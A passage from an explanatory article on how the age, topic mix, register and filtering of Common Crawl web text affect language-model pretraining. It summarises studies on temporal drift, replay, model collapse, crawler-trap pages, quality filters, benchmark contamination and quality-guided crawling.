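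| Summarising news | 0.73 | 2.91 |
| Predicting political affiliation from tweets | 0.28 | 4.93 |
| Classifying names in tweets | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Identifying where an AI paper appeared | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.41 | 2.84 |

The date of the fine-tuning examples matters about seven times as much as the date of the web text. But the web text's date still has an effect when those examples come from the right year, so fine-tuning doesn't fully bring an old model up to date. At 0.41 points a year, a nine-year gap would lower performance by nearly 4 points. A much smaller model, with 20 million parameters, lost only 0.08 points a year on average, possibly because it was too small to learn details that change from year to year.

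The losses occurred in both directions, as models trained on web text from 2022 did worse than older ones on tests from the Obama years. This is good evidence that the date itself matters. If the 2013 text were simply worse, the 2013 model would do worse on all tests. It did better on tests from its own period, which requires some match between the text and the test.

Longpre and colleagues also found that models trained on old snapshots lose more performance on new tests than models trained on new snapshots lose on old tests. This asymmetry is weaker evidence about dates, because the same pattern would appear if the old snapshots were of lower quality. The crawler also switched from blekko's list to harmonic centrality during the period the four versions cover. With one model per version, we can't tell how much of the asymmetry comes from the crawler.

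In their measurements of the text itself, a quality classifier trained to recognise text like Wikipedia and books gave later versions of C4 lower scores. FineWeb's best snapshots are more recent than those versions, so the two results don't directly conflict, but the lower scores are a reason to doubt that snapshots improve steadily.

### Training through 114 snapshots in order

Retraining a model from scratch whenever new snapshots appear is expensive. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer can keep updating one model instead. The researchers used English text from 114 snapshots between May 2013 and July 2024, and made it available to the model one snapshot at a time. They removed near copies only within each snapshot, partly because removing them across snapshots could discard revised pages in which only a few facts had changed. They also left out the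 DCLM quality classifier, because its training data came from all the years and would have given the early models some information from later years.

In a typical run, the model started with 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot. Under the smaller of two training budgets, it then trained on another 110 billion, split equally among the other 113 snapshots, or just under a billion each. The team then tested how well the model predicted unseen pages from all 114 snapshots.

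Models that trained only on the newest text predicted that text well but had forgotten much about earlier snapshots after a few years. The remedy is replay, which mixes old text into each update. If a share α of the update comes from the current snapshot, each of the t − 1 earlier ones contributes (1 − α)/(t − 1). The team tried two main settings:

- With α = 1/t, every snapshot seen so far gets an equal share. By the last update, the current one supplies less than 1% of the text, and the model learns too little from it.
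- With α = ½, the current snapshot always supplies half. In the last update, each earlier one supplies about 0.4%.

The best combination used a fixed share of old text and smaller and smaller adjustments to the model over the years. On general web text, it nearly matched a series of seven models trained from scratch at intervals of about two years. Training the seven models took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as training the single updated model.

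The forgetting shows that text from different snapshots differs enough to affect a model with 3 billion parameters. The cause is unclear, because both the web and the crawler's choice of pages changed over those eleven years. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in other tests by using text from fixed sources with known dates, such as answers on the question site Stack Exchange and official software manuals. Replay made models worse at predicting answers on Stack Overflow, a programming site, and the manual for PyTorch, a machine-learning library that changes quickly. It helped with mathematics and with the manual for NumPy, an older and more stable library. The crawler can't have caused this difference, since the test text doesn't come from Common Crawl. Old web text therefore seems to harm models on subjects that change fast and help them on more stable ones.

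### Knowledge older than the newest snapshot

Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's training data, but the model may predict text from an earlier period best. *Dated Data* tests this by measuring how well models predict successive versions of the same Wikipedia articles. A model should best predict the version most like its training text, so the paper treats that version's date as the model's effective cutoff. For several models, the effective cutoff was earlier than the date of their newest training data.

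Old text in new snapshots is one cause, and the way developers remove duplicates is another. If two versions of an article share 70% of their five-word sequences, FineWeb's method would fail to detect the match 44% of the time, so several outdated versions can stay in the corpus beside the current one. FineWeb also keeps one copy of a duplicated text from each snapshot. If another website copied an article in 2016 and left it online, that version can enter the corpus dozens of times, while a version from the last crawl enters only once or twice.

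The effective cutoff also depends on the subject. A model's training data may include last year's election results from news sites, while most of its text about a small town dates from 2016. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench* therefore lists up to two detected cutoffs per model beside the date the developer states.

Comparing models by their newest snapshot understates how much their training text differs in age. Two corpora that both end in July 2024 may contain very different amounts of text from 2016, depending on how many older snapshots the developers included and how they removed duplicates.

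### AI text and model collapse

If models train on text from earlier models, they may gradually lose the rarer parts of human writing, a process known as model collapse. A simple statistical example starts with 100 numbers. Each round replaces them with 100 new numbers drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the current ones. On average, the variance falls by 1% each round, because a small sample tends to miss the extremes, and 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds.

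The result is very different if every round includes fresh human data. If 24% of the numbers come from the previous round and 76% from the original distribution, the variance settles only about 1% below its original value. The 24% is the share of AI text that Visokay and colleagues estimate for August 2026. Language models are far more complicated than a normal distribution, so the example can't predict how much they would lose. But it does show that we can learn little about training on a mixture from an experiment that replaces all human text with AI output.

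The share of AI text in training data also depends on how many old snapshots a developer uses. By mid-2025, FineWeb had grown to 18.5 trillion tokens, of which 4.0 trillion, or 22%, came from snapshots from 2023 onwards. The estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply that AI text rose from about 2% to 15% of pages over that period. If the filters remove AI and human text at the same rate, and AI and human pages are equally long, AI text makes up only about 2% of the whole corpus, compared with about 15% of the latest snapshot alone.

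FineWeb's per-snapshot models are some evidence against a rapid decline, since the models trained on snapshots from early 2024 were good despite the AI text in the data. But those snapshots contained far less AI text than current ones do, and the models were small. The tests could also miss the kind of loss expected from model collapse. A model might answer common science questions as well as before but do worse on obscure subjects or produce less varied writing.

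Some researchers look for signs of collapse in the text itself. *Future of AI Models* (2025) describes a method that converts English Wikipedia pages from each year of Common Crawl into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then measures whether the pages become more alike. The study uses only Wikipedia because the variety of the wider web could hide such a trend. But developers train models on the wider web, so a trend hidden by its variety may have little effect on those models. Wikipedia pages could also become more alike because editors adopt common templates, or because the crawler picks different articles.

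Other machine-made text reaches the snapshots because website owners want to sabotage AI training. A tool called Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages filled with nonsense generated from word frequencies in existing text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced 53 pages from one such maze to four Common Crawl snapshots from 2025 and found one of the pages in FineWeb. The language filter had rated that page as English with 98.5% confidence.

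The researchers' reconstruction of FineWeb's filters lets 3.0% of the maze pages through. The snapshot with the surviving page had captured 34 maze pages, so they would expect one to survive. If that page has 500 tokens, it makes up about three billionths of the snapshot's text in FineWeb, far too little to affect a model noticeably. A larger attack would be more of a concern, because these filters check a page's form and not whether it makes sense.

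## Training experiments that change topic, register and quality

Two snapshots differ in many ways at once, so you can't tell which difference mattered by comparing models trained on them. Other experiments start from one collection of text and change only the kinds of page used for training. They give developers some idea of which changes in a snapshot's contents matter.

### Mixtures predicted by very small models

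Wettig and colleagues used their 24 topics and 24 formats to look for a better data mixture than the natural one in their 200-billion-token corpus. Training a full-size model on every candidate would have cost too much, so they adapted a method called RegMix, which predicts the results from very small models:

1. They drew 512 random mixtures of the 24 topics and trained a model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of each.
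2. They measured how well each small model predicted the correct answers to questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, two of the benchmarks that FineWeb's makers had used.
3. They fitted a set of decision trees that estimates this result from the topic shares.
4. They searched millions of hypothetical mixtures for the best estimate, without letting any topic exceed 6.5 times its share of the corpus.

They then did the same for formats. Training each set of 512 small models took about 360 hours on H100 processors, roughly as long as training two of the 1-billion-parameter models in the final test. For that test, they trained a separate model on 29 billion tokens of each kind of text and ran it on nine benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out the two benchmarks that guided the search.

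| Training text | All nine benchmarks | Other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Plain corpus | 51.6% | 53.8% |
| Topic mixture | 53.7% | 56.6% |
| Format mixture | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Topic and format mixture | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter and the mixture | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| DCLM's filter | 55.1% | 57.6% |
| DCLM's filter and the mixture | 56.1% | 58.3% |

Changing the mixture helped about as much as FineWeb-Edu's filter. The 0.4-point gap between them is too small to mean much with only one model trained on each. The mixture's gain on the other seven benchmarks (3.2 points) is as large as its overall gain, so the search did more than tune the text to two tests. However, some of the seven, such as ARC's science questions, are similar to those two.

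The team combined topics and formats by multiplying their shares. The chosen mixtures give science and technology 25.5% and tutorials 20.3%, so science tutorials should make up 5.2% of the training text, or 1.5 billion tokens. If topics and formats were independent, the whole corpus would contain only about 0.3 billion tokens of such tutorials. When a category fell short like this, the team used every available page in it and added more from the other categories. To combine the mixture with a filter, the team took the highest-scoring pages in each category until it reached its planned share.

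The Allen Institute divided Olmo 3's web text into 24 topics, each with 20 quality tiers, which makes the same kind of selection possible in a much larger open model. A developer can set a share and a separate quality threshold for each topic.

### Different benchmarks, different mixtures

When the team searched for the best mixture for each benchmark separately, the results had little in common.

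| Category | Corpus | Mixture for MMLU | Mixture for HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3% | 0.1% | 12.3% |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% |

The topic and format mixture for MMLU raised the MMLU score from 30.3% to 33.2% but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 54.1%. The mixture for HellaSwag raised the HellaSwag score to 61.4% and left MMLU at 30.2%. A snapshot with more tutorials and fewer research papers could therefore look better or worse depending on the benchmark. The FineWeb paper ranked snapshots by their average benchmark score, so the choice of benchmarks must have influenced the ranking.

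### Topics and formats that quality filters change

A quality filter also changes the mixture, even if its makers never consider topics. Wettig and colleagues counted how often each category appeared in the text that each filter selected from their corpus.

| Category | Corpus | FineWeb-Edu's filter | DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
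| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative Writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Product Page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter selected about 15% of the corpus, so it kept about 58% of the science and technology text but only 3% of the entertainment text. If the next snapshot had twice as many entertainment pages, a corpus built with this filter would hardly change, but losing science pages would change it noticeably.

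The team measured how much of each filter's benefit comes from its choice of categories by copying its topic and format shares but picking pages at random within every category. The copy of FineWeb-Edu's mixture scored 53.8%, achieving 84% of that filter's gain over the plain corpus. The copy of DCLM's mixture scored 52.8%, achieving 35% of DCLM's gain. A larger share of DCLM's gain than of FineWeb-Edu's seems to come from choosing better pages within a category, perhaps ones with clearer explanations or fewer errors.

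Filtering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web pages, which the benchmark average doesn't reflect. On unseen text from the plain corpus, perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained on unfiltered text, 12.9 for the one trained on the copied mixture, and 14.7 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection.

### Models trained on single registers

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues in the Turku group (2025) tested registers more directly in *Register Always Matters*. They trained a separate model on each register in HPLT's English text, which comes from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. They used a version without HPLT's last cleaning rules, because those might remove more of some registers than others. They trained each 1.71-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, repeating text when a register had fewer. They averaged each model's scores over the nine benchmarks used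 in the WebOrganizer tests.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both how-to and informational description | 46.5% |
| All registers in their natural proportions | 45.7% |
| Description of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News (part of narrative) | 41.8% |
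| Informational persuasion | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

The first row covers pages that the classifier gave both labels. Training on these pages worked better than training on either register alone, and they were the only selection in the table to beat the natural mix.

The team then trained on mixes with equal parts of several registers. Training on how-to pages, descriptions and pages with both labels gave a score of 46.6%, the same as training on FineWeb. Adding opinion raised the score to 47.5%, the best result in the study. Adding narrative as well gave 47.2%, and then adding interactive discussion gave 46.4%. Each addition also reduced the share of the registers already in the mix, so a lower score doesn't prove that the new text did harm.

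The team was surprised that news did poorly and that opinion, a register that includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, did well. The study trained only one model per selection, so small differences, such as 47.5% versus 47.2%, could be chance. The 2.9-point gap between opinion and news is more convincing, and the WebOrganizer results agree on news, since the mixture for both benchmarks reduced news articles from 9.0% to 3.1%. That mixture also removed almost all user reviews, so reviews may not be the part of the opinion register that helps.

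These results suggest that bans by news publishers would hardly lower a model's scores on such benchmarks. But the results are weak evidence about the value of news, because none of the nine benchmarks tests knowledge of recent events. The news model did better than the narrative model on MMLU and the harder ARC questions, perhaps because news articles cover subjects like politics and business.

The model trained only on advertising and other sales text was one of the weakest. Such a model lacks most of what the benchmarks require, so its scores don't show how much harm a modest increase in sales pages would do. A useful follow-up would raise the share of sales text in small steps, for example from 10% to 15% and 20%, and train several models at each step.

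### Removing low-quality or toxic pages

Longpre and colleagues ran some of the earliest controlled tests of filters, training 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered versions of C4. They filtered for quality with their classifier for text like Wikipedia and books, and for toxicity with Perspective, a tool trained on labelled forum comments to score insults, threats and obscenity. They also ran both filters in reverse, removing the highest-quality or the least toxic pages. The table shows the average change in question-answering performance relative to unfiltered C4.

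| Pages removed | Text left | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality | 73% | +1.2% |
| Lowest quality | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

Removing about a quarter of the text raised performance by 1.2% when the removed pages were those the classifier scored lowest for quality, but lowered it by 2.0% when they were those Perspective scored most toxic. The amount of text removed therefore can't fully explain the changes in performance.

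Part of the reason may be that toxic text is not necessarily low in quality. In C4, pages that Perspective rated highly toxic were about 2.5 times as long as average, and the quality classifier tended to score them higher than less toxic pages. Books in the Pile also combined high quality with strong language. The Pile is a corpus of filtered Common Crawl text, books, research papers, code and other sources.

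Models trained without the most toxic pages produced less toxic text but were worse at recognising it, which is a disadvantage for moderating a forum. Quality filtering made models produce more toxic text and recognise it better. Reversing the quality filter also made models produce more toxic text, so a single quality score doesn't explain how much they produce.

The effects of quality filtering also varied by category. When filtering left only 46% of the text, performance on questions about books fell by 6.7%, while most other categories still improved. Academic and biomedical questions benefited most from mild filtering, although the classifier gives low scores to writing in those fields.

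In another experiment, the team removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1% |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −1.2% |
| Other academic writing | 13% | +0.2% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% |

Removing Common Crawl lowered performance by 5.9% even on academic questions, whereas removing the academic sources raised it by 2.2%. The team suggests that the web covers enough subjects to make up for the missing papers. The questions also rarely needed science beyond the level found on Wikipedia, and none required programming, so the results understate the value of papers and code for more specialised uses.

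### Filters and benchmark text

Critics object that filters may raise benchmark scores by choosing text that resembles the benchmarks. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French and English models built partly to avoid this. Their classifier imitates a Llama model's judgment of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, instead of educational value. Another language model, used as a judge, tended to prefer text written by the versions trained mostly on data it selected to text from comparable models. However, those versions scored lower on benchmarks than most models of similar size.

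This comparison is weak evidence against educational filters, because the Gaperon models also trained on FineWeb-Edu and differed from their competitors in software and training schedule. In a more controlled test with 50 billion tokens per model, the two datasets with the highest average scores across five benchmarks were FineWeb-Edu and the top tenth of pages as ranked by the new classifier. A filter aimed at general quality can therefore do well on benchmarks at that scale.

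The team's study of HellaSwag further supports the objection. Many HellaSwag questions come from WikiHow, a how-to website, and the rest from video captions. This probably explains why tutorials helped so much in the WebOrganizer tests, and why the how-to model of Myntti and colleagues beat almost every other single-register model on HellaSwag. Godey's team searched the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, and found that it contained the correct ending of 19% of the WikiHow questions word for word, along with the sentence before it.

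| Model | Video captions | All WikiHow questions | WikiHow questions found in OLMo 2's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 59.7% | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| Gaperon, 1.5 billion parameters | 48.8% | 53.8% | 55.9% |

Exact copies explain little of the gap between the two models. If the copied questions are no easier than the others, OLMo 2 would have scored about 71.4% on WikiHow without them, one point lower. It also did better than the other model on the video captions. But training on thousands of other WikiHow guides may help a model with the style of the questions, even if the answers were not in its training data.

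Godey and colleagues also found that common quality classifiers tend to give leaked benchmark questions very high scores, so filtering with them can inadvertently make leaks more common. If one page in a million contains a leaked question, and a filter keeps all of those pages but only a tenth of pages overall, the share rises tenfold to one page in 100,000.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) offers a partial reply by testing a different filter. The study searched for 13-word sequences shared with 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks, removed the overlapping text, selected the training pages again and retrained models with 1.34 billion parameters. The filter still did better than random selection, so copied questions can't explain this filter's gain. The broader objection remains, because a page can share a benchmark's subjects and style without containing any of its questions.

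Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, offer another explanation of why filters work. They studied classifiers that learn to distinguish a reference collection of good text from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier of this kind, trained on equal numbers of both, gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference collection and on the web. Suppose formal essays make up 4% of both, while worked solutions to science problems make up 1% of the reference collection and 0.1% of the web. Essays then score 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, and solutions score 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91. The filter ranks the solutions higher, although essays are four times as common in the collection it is meant to match.

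In the team's tests with 350-million-parameter models, stricter filtering usually improved answers to school science questions. With most reference collections, however, very strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the reference text. Models trained on filtered web pages could outperform models trained on the reference collection. The team concludes that such filters work mainly by removing poor text. But it also found that the highest-scoring part of a reference collection resembled the science benchmark more closely than the rest did, so the effect of removing poor text may be hard to separate from the effect of making the training data more like the benchmark.

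Style alone can also change whether a text passes a filter. In an example from *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, a text that failed an educational filter passes once it sounds like Wikipedia.

### Choosing pages during the crawl

All of these filters work on pages a crawler has already fetched. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, by Malte Ostendorff of the Common Crawl Foundation, examines whether the crawler could collect more high-scoring pages. The proposed method fetches three pages from every host, scores them with a quality classifier, and uses the rest of the crawl budget on the hosts whose samples scored highest.

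In a hypothetical crawl of ten hosts with 100 pages each, 80% of the pages on one host are good, compared with 5% on each of the other nine. A crawler that can fetch 127 pages would find about 16 good ones if it divided its fetches equally among the hosts. If it first fetched three pages from each host and could identify the best host from those samples, it could fetch that host's remaining 97 pages and find about 81 good pages in total.

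Real samples are less reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between the quality of three sampled pages and that of the host's other pages, and 0.57 with five sampled pages. Even so, in simulations the method found up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every host to equal depth. The advantage fell to 1.7 times as the crawl budget grew, because a crawler that can fetch most pages gains less from choosing among them. Deeply crawling the hosts with the highest harmonic centrality, which is closer to what Common Crawl does now, was hardly better than equal depth.

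Ostendorff simulated these crawls on pages that Common Crawl had already collected, and trained no models on the results. Ostendorff's paper cites an earlier simulation that did include training, *Craw4LLM* (2025), which used a collection of 900 million web pages. Models trained on pages from a crawl guided by a quality classifier reached 95.3% of the performance achieved with an ideal selection, compared with 78.1% for a random crawl and 69.5% for one that preferred pages with many incoming links. Ostendorff also cites a DCLM experiment that divided documents into five groups by PageRank and found that none was better for training than a random sample. The snapshots' shift towards less prominent websites may therefore have little effect on benchmark scores by itself.

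A crawler that selects pages by quality score would also build the classifier's biases into the archive, and developers could not undo them. Every user, including linguists and historians, would get fewer pages from hosts in languages or styles that the classifier scores poorly. Ostendorff suggests reserving part of the budget for broader exploration. The mix of topics and registers would also change on the day the new policy began, causing another break in comparisons between snapshots like the one in 2017.

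### From small models to large ones

Nearly all of these experiments used models with fewer than two billion parameters, because training many large models costs too much. The WebOrganizer results are encouraging for this approach, since mixtures chosen using 50-million-parameter models also worked for models almost 30 times as large. In a separate check on 50 mixtures, the rank correlation between predicted and measured results was 0.91. That check also used small models, so it doesn't measure how well the predictions carry over to larger ones, which Wettig and colleagues call uncertain.

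Small models can also miss effects. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the best model in the WebOrganizer table scored only about 34%. Such models are unlikely to reveal which text helps with long proofs or large programs, for instance. In the experiments on the age of web text, outdated text hurt the 20-million-parameter model's performance much less than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's.

The effect of data selection can also depend on how long a model is trained. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between selecting data so that a model learns faster and selecting it so that the model ends up better. It shows mathematically that selection can improve the best attainable result only if the original training text differs from the text or tasks on which the model will be judged. Otherwise, a model trained on unselected text eventually catches up.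 In one test, the training text and the target had the same proportions of seven sources. Five published methods for choosing a mixture gave average perplexities between 19.66 and 20.17, compared with 19.71 for equal shares. With a margin of about 0.15, none was clearly better than equal shares.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to predict whether a gain from selecting text could last. They train one model on the unselected text and measure the difference between its errors on that text and its errors on the target text. They then subtract the same difference for a reference model, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. If a clear difference remains, selection could bring a lasting benefit. Web pages and exam questions differ a lot, so a mixture with more science could well improve exam scores permanently. A mixture that only helps a model learn ordinary web text faster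 would lose its advantage in a long training run.

Large models also need more text than some categories contain. WebOrganizer's corpus has 8.2 billion tokens of science and technology text. A run of 29 billion tokens using the mixture for both benchmarks needs 7.4 billion of them, so no page has to appear twice. A run of 200 billion tokens with the same corpus and mixture would need 51 billion, so each science page would have to appear about six times.
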